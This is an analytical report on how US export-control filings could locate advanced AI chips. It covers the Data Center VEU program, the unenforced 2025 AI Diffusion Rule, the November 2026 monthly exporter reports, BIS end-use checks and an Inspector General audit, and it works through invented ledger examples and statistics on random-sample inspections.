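It is unclear whether any operator ever filed such a report. The October 2024 rule reprinted the public list of eleven companies, ten with sites in China and one in India. All were General VEUs, and no entry named the control codes for AI chips. This shows only that BIS had authorized no data centers on the day the program opened. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China* later removed three of the eleven: Intel's former plant in Dalian and the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK hynix.

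There is no known official notice of an authorized data center. Checking every amendment to the list between October 2024 and November 2026 would settle whether any was authorized, because exporters could use the authorization only for listed companies. Until someone finds an entry for a data center, a census should count zero chips as located through this program.

There are reasons to expect few entries or none. The first reports would have been due on 15 January 2025, the day the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register and replaced the original authorization with two new versions. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. An operator considering an application after that would have had to prepare detailed security plans for a program with an uncertain future, when its suppliers could apply for ordinary licenses instead.

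### What ended in November 2026

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight both report that the November 2026 rule removed the Data Center VEU. If BIS never authorized a data center under the program, BIS lost no existing data, but the removal ended the general duty to report what a data center currently holds.

The General VEU still exists but is of little use for finding AI chips. In the November 2024 text, it applied only to China and India. It did not exclude AI chips by name, and the entries for Samsung and SK hynix covered almost any US-controlled goods needed to make memory chips. BIS has since removed those entries. The program also required reexporters to report each year on what they had shipped, but it did not require the listed companies to report their inventory.

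A seller now generally needs an individual license to supply a data center in Saudi Arabia. The new monthly reports under the November 2026 rule cover certain sales to other countries, and they record what a seller supplied rather than what the site still holds. BIS can still require regular inventories as a condition of a license, this time with serial numbers and a separate count for each building.

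## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have counted chips worldwide

In January 2025, three months after opening the VEU program to data centers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the far broader AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send AI chips to any country, capped how much computing power most countries could buy, and committed BIS to keeping a running total for each. BIS never enforced it, but it is probably the closest the United States has come to a worldwide ledger of AI chips.

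### Which countries had a limit

The rule sorted the world into groups that had no short names. "Partner", "capped" and "embargoed" are used here for convenience.

| Group | Members | How a seller could supply chips | Limit for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Without a license, if the buyer signed a certificate | None |
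| Capped | All countries in neither of the other groups, such as Poland, India and Brazil | With a license, as a small order, or to a validated end user | 790,000,000 TPP of licensed chips |
| Embargoed | Country Group D:5 and Macau | With a license, which BIS would normally refuse | None set |

BIS chose partners whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

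Whether a buyer needed a license depended on its nationality as well as its location. An Indian company needed a license to buy chips for a data center in Osaka, but a Japanese company did not.

The certificate that partner-country buyers signed would have been of little use for counting chips. Buyers promised once not to pass the chips to prohibited users or rent them to companies from outside the partner countries for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253,000,000 TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s. The model certificate in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, contains a general description of the goods and their control codes, but no quantity or address. So the Japanese firm that buys 10,000 accelerators for Osaka would still have left no file at BIS, and a firm buying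 100,000 would have left one certificate that didn't state how many it bought.

### The country limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit for a capped country was 50,000 H100s for 2025 through 2027 combined. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* gives the same figure. The limit was about 22,000 chips for the newer B200. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Once a country had used up its limit, BIS would refuse further applications.

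To keep the tally, BIS required applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each product, file a separate application for each country, and attach a purchase order. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the order, and the license would normally last one year instead of four. These changes would have made license records match actual shipments more closely, although a buyer could still cancel an order.

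The regulation called the limit an "installed base", but BIS planned to measure it by adding up the total processing performance (TPP) it had licensed since the start of 2025. Chips that arrived earlier would not have counted, and licensed chips would have counted even if they were never shipped. According to the preamble, chips that failed, were moved away or were resold would stop counting. The binding paragraph on country limits includes no such deduction, so it is unclear how BIS would have treated those chips.

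### Validated end users and their ceilings

Companies that wanted more chips than the limit allowed could apply for one of the two new versions of the Data Center VEU. Chips supplied under either did not count toward the host country's limit.

Companies headquartered in partner countries could get universal status, which let them receive chips anywhere outside the embargoed group. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security let each company put at most 25 percent of its total computing power outside the partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with 1,000,000 H100s could therefore have placed up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in capped countries. It could have put up to 70,000 in a single capped country such as Poland, which is more than Poland's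 entire limit.

To check these percentages, BIS needed to know the company's worldwide total, including its chips at home. Validated companies therefore had to send BIS "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August, in addition to the inventory reports already described. Universal companies also had to give 180 days' notice, with an address, before sending chips to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. These requirements were the most valuable part of the rule for a census. Read literally, the clause on installed chips leaves out facilities in capped countries. This may be a drafting error, since BIS was most worried about diversion in those countries.

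National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, but it covered only one country at a time. Each company had a ceiling that rose over three years:

| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
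| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS set the ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings applied to the chips a company currently held, so chips it had scrapped or resold no longer counted. By 2027 a single company could have held more than six times its host country's limit, and several companies could have done so in the same country. The country limit of 50,000 therefore did not cap the total number of chips in a country.

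### Small orders

A buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The limit applied per ultimate parent company and counted shipments from all suppliers together. Distributors could not use this exception, so the seller had to ship directly to the buyer.

The rule required sellers to obtain a certificate before each sale that the buyer was still under its annual limit, and to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the annual limit.

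The certificate was again the weak point, because it named the buyer and the type of goods but not the quantity. A company that bought 1,620 H100s in nine lots of 180 would have stayed below both thresholds, and BIS would have received nine certificates with no chip counts.

### One country's ledger for a year

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and Poland began 2026 with 8,000 H100s installed before 2025 and none of its limit used. The buyers and quantities below are invented.

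| Month | Event | Change in chips in Poland | Deducted from the limit | Left in the limit | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | BIS licenses 20,000 chips for a Polish cloud company, which takes only 14,000 | +14,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | Application and purchase order |
| March | A university buys 1,500 in one small order | +1,500 | 0 | 30,000 | Certificate and advance notice |
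| April | A hospital buys 100 | +100 | 0 | 30,000 | Certificate |
| May | An American company with universal status installs 30,000 | +30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | Company's accounting |
| June | A Polish company with national status installs 60,000 | +60,000 | 0 | 30,000 | Company's accounting |
| August | BIS licenses 10,000 for a German company's site in Poland, and all arrive | +10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Application and purchase order |
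| September | A factory builds 5,000 chips into servers and exports them | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | Nothing |
| November | 200 of the cloud company's chips fail | −200 | 0 | 20,000 | Nothing |

The German company's chips would have counted even though Germany is a partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that any total processing performance (TPP) approved under a license counts against the host country. The factory's chips would not have counted, because a separate exception covered manufacturing and storage. The factory's suppliers would have had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving it, but not file them.

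At the end of the year, Poland's ledger shows 30,000 chips, but the country contains 123,400. An official who used all the files could count 121,500, which is within 2 percent of the true number. The two validated companies report 90,000 chips, the licenses cover 30,000, and the university's notice adds 1,500 if it gives the quantity.

The estimate comes close partly by luck, because its errors nearly cancel. It includes 6,200 chips that never arrived or no longer work, and it omits 8,100 that were in the country before 2025 or went to the hospital. The companies' own accounts are more useful because they cover 73 percent of the chips in the country and should show which buildings those chips are in, assuming BIS had required this for capped countries.

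### What the ledger would have missed

Domestic sales would still have needed no license, so BIS would have learned about chips in the United States only from companies with validated status, which would have had to report what they and their affiliates held. If all the largest cloud companies had obtained that status, their reports might have covered a large share of the American stock.

Most chips in partner countries would also have gone uncounted, since their buyers needed only the certificate. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* repeats a common defense of the rule, that most of the world's AI data center capacity is in the United States and the partner countries. If so, BIS would have counted most carefully in the remaining countries, which had the fewest chips.

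The country ledgers also excluded every chip installed before 2025 and every small order. None of the records would have included chips that foreign companies made and sold outside US jurisdiction, and a smuggled chip would not have appeared under the country where it ended up.

### The case for the rule

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and BIS expected them to need many more by the end of the decade. BIS reasoned that a government could therefore influence where frontier training happens by controlling large shipments of chips, while leaving small buyers alone. People abroad could still use the most advanced models over the internet, because the rule put no new restrictions on that.

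The argument for covering the whole world was that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where sales needed no license. They could have moved to other countries if BIS had extended its controls only to the ones they used. A worldwide requirement would let BIS examine any suspicious sale and would provide "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses of advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips). The rule might have achieved much of this in the capped countries, but the exemptions for partner countries removed most of the visibility there to reduce paperwork.

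### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, asked the new administration to rethink the rule, complaining that BIS had issued it without formally consulting the industry. BIS had invited comments and postponed most of the requirements for 120 days, but the rule was already law when companies commented.

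Much of the Association's criticism concerned the country limits. India and Luxembourg would have had the same limit, although India has about 2,000 times as many people. BIS could answer that a large country could seek a higher limit and that its companies could apply for national status. But national status also required an arrangement between the two governments, so a country on poor terms with the United States might have got neither.

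The Association also objected that the capped group included more than twenty NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia. The correct number is 19, because 13 of NATO's 32 members were on the partner list. BIS published its two criteria for partners but did not explain how any particular country had failed to meet them.

A single large cloud company could also have used up a country's entire limit, and the Association predicted that companies would apply early and for more chips than they needed to shut out competitors. The purchase orders and one-year licenses would have made this harder. But a purchase order could be contingent on the license, so a company could have reserved much of a country's limit at little cost. With hoarding, a census based on licenses would have counted more chips that never arrived.

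The Association also complained that the rule would count the same chips several times, because wafers and dies cross several borders before they become finished chips. In its example, 900,000 TPP of actual computing power, about 57 H100s, appeared as 2,700,000 across the countries' ledgers. The manufacturing exception would have largely solved this, because BIS said that shipments under it would not count. Some double counting could have remained, since the exception did not cover repairs or state-controlled companies. The Association also pointed out that a foundry often can't calculate the TPP of an unfinished chip if BIS has not approved the designer, because the foundry is not allowed to rely on that designer's specifications. If such a shipment needed a license, the applicant would have had no reliable TPP figure to enter.

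The Association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system. BIS had estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions, less than 3 percent of the roughly 30,500 license applications it processed in 2025. That seems low for a worldwide license requirement, unless BIS expected nearly all sales to go through the exceptions and validated companies.

For governments in the capped group, the main issue was access to computing power. CSIS argued that the limits would push their countries toward open-source AI, where China is the most prolific contributor. It disputed the defense that few countries would notice the limits, saying that Malaysia had been on course to become the third-largest data center country by 2026 and that India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore would also suffer. The Association similarly expected foreign customers to switch to hardware from other countries. Nobody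 can test either prediction, because the limits never applied, but US records would have covered a smaller share of the world's chips if buyers had switched to Chinese ones.

### From publication to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department announced on 12 May that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

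The formal rescission took another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced monthly exporter reports. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked in late August 2026, still contained the reporting duties and geographic limits for validated companies. Leaving unenforced text in the regulations also caused the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries.

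The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a tally in January 2025, when it put a "Country Allocation Dashboard" online with each country's limit and the "TPP licensed to date". BIS first said that counting had started on 1 January and later changed the date to 13 January. It last updated the dashboard on 10 February, three months before exporters would have had to comply. Any licensed TPP on it by then would have come mainly from licenses that older rules already required, for countries such as Saudi Arabia, and BIS already has those records.

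BIS may have received some other filings, because the exceptions were available as soon as the rule took effect. For example, a seller could have shipped a small order to Saudi Arabia in March 2025 and sent BIS the certificate. But BIS is not known to have published any totals from such filings or to have received an accounting from any validated company, so a census should count no chips as located through the AI Diffusion Rule.

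## Monthly exporter reports under the November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who uses a new exclusion to send AI chips without a license to an American company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report the shipment to BIS by the start of the next month. This rule is much narrower than the one it replaced, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered most of the world but which companies never had to comply with.

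The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Locating chips was not its main purpose. Much of the new paperwork therefore concerns a data center's customers, and a good part of it never reaches BIS.

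### The license requirement and its exclusion

BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The license requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a license to sell used servers to another Malaysian company. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

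BIS decides applications case by case. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). Most license exceptions are unavailable, but the one for chips sent abroad for manufacturing can still apply.

The exclusion covers shipments whose ultimate consignee or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company can receive 20,000 chips without a BIS license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The exclusion applies only if the seller files the monthly report, so a seller that fails to report has also shipped without a required license. This gives sellers a stronger reason to file than an ordinary paperwork duty would.

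Law firms disagree about who has to file the reports. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipients must. Morrison Foerster's reading fits the report's contents better, since they describe a transaction rather than an inventory. The disagreement matters for locating chips because the sender usually knows only where it sent them, while the recipient knows where they are now.

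The monthly reports close one of the larger gaps in the older records, as long as the sender files them. A server flown from Taiwan to an American company's data center in Malaysia should now appear in a report with a quantity and a date.

### What a monthly report contains

The reporting duty is in section 743.10 of the EAR. The National Law Review gives these fields:

| Field | Use for a census |
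|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents | Total chips by corporate group |
| Ultimate destination | Assign chips to a country, and possibly to a site |
| Any additional end users | Identify other companies that will use the chips |
| Control code, down to the paragraph | Separate chips from servers |
| Product name and SKU (the seller's stock number) | Identify the exact model |
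| TPP | Convert the shipment into H100-equivalents |
| Quantity | Count the units shipped |
| Transaction date | Place the shipment in time |

Some of these fields fix problems with the older records. An official who wants a total for one corporate group doesn't have to work out which subsidiaries belong to it, as they would for Tencent in the China applications. The SKU and TPP should also show whether "100 units" means chips or servers. For example, if each unit has a TPP of 126,400, the units are servers with eight H100s.

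The reported quantity is also more useful than the maximum a license allows, because it is the amount actually shipped. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. A company that shipped chips on 30 November 2026 had to report them the next day, and one that shipped on 1 December had until 4 January. The Data Center VEU reports, by comparison, could be more than six months out of date.

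The reports may not give an address. "Ultimate destination" could mean a building or only a country, and other reporting requirements in the same part of the EAR suggest a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 743*, as it stood in December 2025, required exporters of certain sensitive goods to report the "country of ultimate destination" and the number of units. When BIS wanted an address, it asked for one explicitly. Exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries had to give the end user's name, address and telephone number, plus the carrier and waybill number.

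The fields for AI chips do not include serial numbers, although the computer exporters had to list them. Exporters who shipped more than 100 thermal imaging cameras without an individual license to certain countries also had to list them, so BIS appears to ask for less detail about a shipment of AI servers than about a shipment of cameras.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ask for more information in its filing instructions, which it publishes separately. Its web page, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, links to the instructions and says they may change. Unless the instructions require a site address, a census should treat the monthly report as a sale record that also gives the country.

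### When chips move after delivery

The reports record shipments, so whether BIS learns that chips were moved later depends on where they go. Suppose an American company has data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, all initially without chips. The events below are invented and involve only H100s.

| Date | Event | New report to BIS | Sum of all reports | Chips in the five countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
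| January 2027 | A builder in Taiwan ships 8,000 chips to Singapore | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| March 2027 | The company sends 2,000 of them to Malaysia | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| June 2027 | It moves 1,000 chips between two of its buildings in Malaysia | None | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| September 2027 | It sends 3,000 chips from Singapore to Japan | None | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The March shipment is a reexport to one of the five countries, so it needs either a license or a report. The June move, like the earlier one across town, is not a transfer under the EAR. The September shipment is also a reexport, but the company ordinarily needs no license to send chips to Japan, so it has nothing to report.

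By the end of the year, the reports add up to twice the number of chips in the five countries. A careful official could correct part of the error, because the March report should name the same American company as sender and recipient, which suggests that the 2,000 chips came from its existing stock. Serial numbers would let the official confirm this. But the official could not tell from the reports that 3,000 chips had gone to Japan, because no report of that shipment exists.

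### The control on data centers with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule, section 744.24, requires a license for chips going to data centers that give companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The requirement applies even in Japan and other allied countries, but only if the seller has "knowledge" that its chips are going to such a data center. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

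The threshold applies to the computing power the Chinese customer can use, not the size of the data center. An operator in Osaka with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer without triggering the requirement, since 700 chips at 15,800 TPP each total 11,060,000 TPP. Renting the developer another 100 at a linked site would bring the total to 12,640,000 TPP and trigger the requirement. Katten describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

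It is less clear how the threshold applies if the operator rents 700 chips to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) uses the plural "covered entities" when describing the threshold. If the threshold applies to each company separately, those 3,500 chips could serve Chinese customers without producing a license file.

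The control also covers indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a Singaporean intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires a seller to know about its customer's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to that information.

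The seller must therefore find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether companies or people from Macau or a D:5 country own or control them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. Katten goes further, saying the seller is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Under either reading, a data center that refuses to answer will find it hard to buy chips without a license.

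A seller that ships without a license must also warn the buyer that providing this kind of access later will require BIS's authorization. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain that authorization. So a data center in Osaka that bought its chips without a license may have to apply for authorization years later if it takes on a large Chinese customer, even if no hardware moves.

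Operators that already had such customers risk future export restrictions if they keep serving them without a license after the 90-day deadline, 17 February 2027. But instead of applying for a license, they can drop the customer or cut its access below the threshold, so the deadline may produce few new license files. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

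Anyone who relies on the exemption for recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees, must file a report with BIS. Legal 500 notes that the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models. The reports may help BIS find computing power that Chinese retailers and social media companies use abroad. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a frontier training run, so an inspector would still have to verify what the chips are doing.

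### Which papers reach BIS

| Paper | Who prepares it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| License application for one of the five countries | Seller | BIS |
| Monthly report under section 743.10 | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | BIS |
| License application under the data center control | Seller, or the data center's owner or operator | BIS |
| Recommender-system filing | Company relying on the exemption | BIS |
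| Records of the data center's customer checks | Data center and seller | Seller's files |
| Notice about later changes of use | Seller | Buyer |

Of these documents, the customer-check records may matter most for allied countries. A seller that supplies 10,000 chips to a Japanese data center still normally sends BIS neither a license application nor a monthly report. But it now has good reason to keep a file on the data center and its customers, and BIS can demand that file. These files weren't designed for counting chips, so an official would have to combine them with the seller's invoices and shipping papers. The official would also need to know which sellers to ask.

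For the five countries, BIS receives two kinds of records whose quantities are difficult to add together. A license application from a Malaysian operator's supplier gives the site's address but only a planned quantity, while a monthly report on an American company's chips gives the quantity shipped but perhaps only the country. If BIS licensed 10,000 chips for the Malaysian operator and received reports of 8,000 for the American company, the total of 18,000 would not tell BIS how many chips were in Malaysia or how many had been shipped there. Requiring delivery reports as a condition of every license would solve much of the problem.

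### What Singapore and Malaysia record themselves

Receiving countries' governments could fill some of the gaps because they can regulate data centers directly. Singapore's government says it tracks the deployment of advanced chips in the country's data centers. If its records show how many chips are at each site and it updates them when chips move, they would be better evidence of location than anything BIS collects under the new rule. The statement doesn't establish either point, and it includes no figure that outsiders could compare with US records.

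Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies need a permit to export American AI chips from the country or move them through it. These permits record departures, while the US reports mostly record arrivals, so subtracting departures from arrivals would give a rough count of the recently delivered chips still in Malaysia. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for permits, so this count would be too high by the number of chips they had taken out.

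Malaysia has also announced plans for the disclosure of chip imports and power use. Inspectors can check a declared chip inventory against power use. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a data center with 8,000 H100s should need about 10 megawatts when they are all busy, not counting cooling. If a site that declares that many never draws more than 4 megawatts, many of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Power readings alone can't show which, but inspectors can use them to decide which buildings to visit first.

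Malaysia evidently doesn't have a usable register of importers yet, since its trade minister has had to ask Washington for their names. The monthly reports should contain some of those names, at least for American companies. Both governments also have a new reason to keep better records. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will look for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and will consider import restrictions and tighter license requirements for them.

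### Coverage and possible changes

The monthly reports cover only shipments made on or after 19 November 2026. A data center in Johor that an American company filled with 30,000 chips in 2025 will not appear in them unless the company ships some of those chips again in a way that requires a report. The reports will cover a growing share of the chips in the five countries as companies replace old hardware, but that replacement will take years.

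The monthly reports also leave out American companies' data centers in Japan, Germany and most other allied countries, as well as all sales within the United States. If buyers shift projects from Malaysia to a country with no license requirement, the reports will cover fewer new chips even if the world's total keeps growing.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so companies must comply while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Adding a street address and serial numbers to the monthly report would be a small change compared with the rest of the rule, and BIS has already required both from exporters of high-performance computers.

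## What end-use checks can confirm

Companies supply nearly all the figures in the license files, shipment filings and monthly reports. End-use checks are BIS's main way of comparing those figures with the hardware. Before deciding on a license application, BIS can order a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer is a real business with a use for the goods. After delivery, officials can use a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods arrived and who is using them. Only a post-shipment verification can confirm a chip's location, because the chip hasn't shipped when a pre-license check takes place.

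### From a shipping record to a visit

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a BIS specialist chooses which sales to check by searching shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for goods, buyers or destinations that look risky. The specialist can also choose sales that needed no license. Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist tries to get documents from the exporter for the visiting officer, such as the invoice, the air waybill, a photograph of the product and a copy of any license.

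Servers flown from Taiwan to other countries have no EEI filing, so the specialist would probably overlook a license-free sale to Japan unless it appeared in an intelligence report.

BIS then notifies the host government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and local authorities. American officials have no right to enter a data center in Malaysia, so they depend on the host government's consent and the company's cooperation. The company often knows about the visit in advance.

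Export control officers, BIS staff stationed abroad, make most of the visits. Special agents based in the United States travel to countries outside the officers' areas. At the site, the officer tries to account for the goods, finds out whether the buyer is using them as the license allows, and collects evidence such as photographs. The Inspector General mentions no minimum number of units the officer must find, so a favorable result for 2,400 chips could mean that the officer matched all 2,400 serial numbers or only 20.

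Each check also covers a single export transaction, which may account for only some of the chips in a data center. In the invented Malaysian case, a check on the first lot would cover 2,400 of the 6,200 chips delivered.

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case management system within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

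| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next | Value for a census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer has the goods and is following the rules | Nothing further | Confirmed location on the day of the visit, for the units the officer identified |
| Unfavorable | Signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | Add the parties to an internal Watch List and open an investigative lead | Possible evidence that chips are not at their recorded address |
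| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Add the parties to the Watch List and consider them for the Unverified List | Still only an address record |

An unverified rating can mean that the company refused to cooperate, the officer could not get into the building, or nobody could find the company. BIS uses the Watch List to scrutinize later license applications more closely. The public Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not establish through a check. Under the EAR, sellers can't use license exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no license. A company that turns inspectors away will therefore find it harder to buy more chips, but BIS still won't know whether the company has the ones already delivered.

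### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's case management system lists 2,988 end-use checks for fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks.

Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks in 2025. The latest known count of these officers is for 2022 and 2023, when BIS had 11, plus one analyst, in ten locations. Congress has since funded more. If there had still been only 11 in 2025, each would have averaged about 147 checks, or roughly three per working week, while also traveling and writing reports.

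Outsiders can't tell how many AI chips' locations BIS has confirmed through end-use checks, because it has published no figure for checks on AI chips. Its annual total of checks covers all the kinds of goods it controls, and even a count of visits to data centers wouldn't show how many chips the officers identified.

### The Inspector General's audit

The May 2026 audit is the best public evidence of how well the checks work, but it concerned goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, often through third countries. It covered fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so BIS may have improved some of its practices since.

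BIS had made 676 checks relating mainly to the two countries. It rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined the files on all 132 checks without a favorable rating and on 25 favorable ones they picked by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who chose the targets and the supervisors who approved the choices and the ratings.

The specialists had no common method for choosing shipments to check. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. Most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets, and kept no record of why they chose a shipment. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General had already criticized inconsistent selection in 2020.

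The files were also incomplete. For 111 of the 157 checks, the case management system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. When the auditors asked, the specialists produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. These proportions don't apply to all 676 checks, because the auditors focused on problem cases. A chip census would need these papers, since they would normally include a count of chips or a list of serial numbers.

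BIS was also slow to act on failed checks. Parties to 15 of the 94 unverified checks never reached the Watch List, and one addition took 706 days. Only eight of the 94 led to an entry on the Unverified List. One company ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist never nominated it. A company's absence from the Unverified List is therefore weak evidence that it has passed a check, or that anyone has tried to visit it.

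The Inspector General observed that officers conduct end-use checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year. BIS fairly objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose little security risk. The 1 percent figure therefore does not show what share of AI chips officers have seen.

BIS argued that its checks were effective because almost 20 percent of those concerning Russia and Belarus did not end favorably. But in most of those cases the officer could not complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 cases, or 5.6 percent. That figure is a poor guide to exports in general, because BIS tries to visit the riskiest buyers.

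BIS accepted four of the audit's six recommendations. It said one of the others, a study of the cost of better software, was redundant because work on the software had already begun. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The Inspector General asked BIS to reconsider, noting that it already sets annual targets for its checks. Without that assessment, BIS has no standard for deciding whether 1,840 visits a year are enough for ordinary enforcement, let alone for a census of chips.

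### What a random sample can establish

An inspector with a good list of serial numbers can learn a lot about one site in a day. Suppose that a share *p* of the chips on the list is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that any one of them is in place is 1 − *p*, so

probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An inspector needs 59 checks to have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip if 5 percent of the chips are missing, and 299 if only 1 percent are.

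| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap | Chips missing at a site that should have 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 100 |

At five minutes each, 59 checks would take about five hours and 299 about 25 hours. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as the site has many more chips than the sample. But the same percentage of missing chips is a larger number at a bigger site. An inspector who makes 59 checks at a site with 100,000 chips could easily miss the loss of 1,000, which is more than the November 2026 rule's threshold for Chinese customers of about 760 H100s.

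The calculation assumes that the list includes every chip that should be there and that the inspector, not the operator, picks the sample. It also assumes that the inspector can reach every machine, that each serial number belongs to the chip it appears to identify, and that the operator can't move chips between buildings during the visit. If chips disappear a whole server at a time, checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one, so the inspector should check 59 different servers.

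Finding all 59 chips in place would be good evidence that fewer than 5 percent are missing. It would not prove that none are missing, and it would provide no information about other sites.

Suppose there are 100 data centers, and the chips have disappeared from five of them. If inspectors visit ten at random and count every chip there, they have a 42 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to visit 45. They would also need a complete list of data centers to choose from, which BIS lacks because some sales don't require a license. Inspectors could improve their odds considerably by visiting sites they find suspicious, but they could not then treat those sites as typical of the rest.

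### Megaspeed

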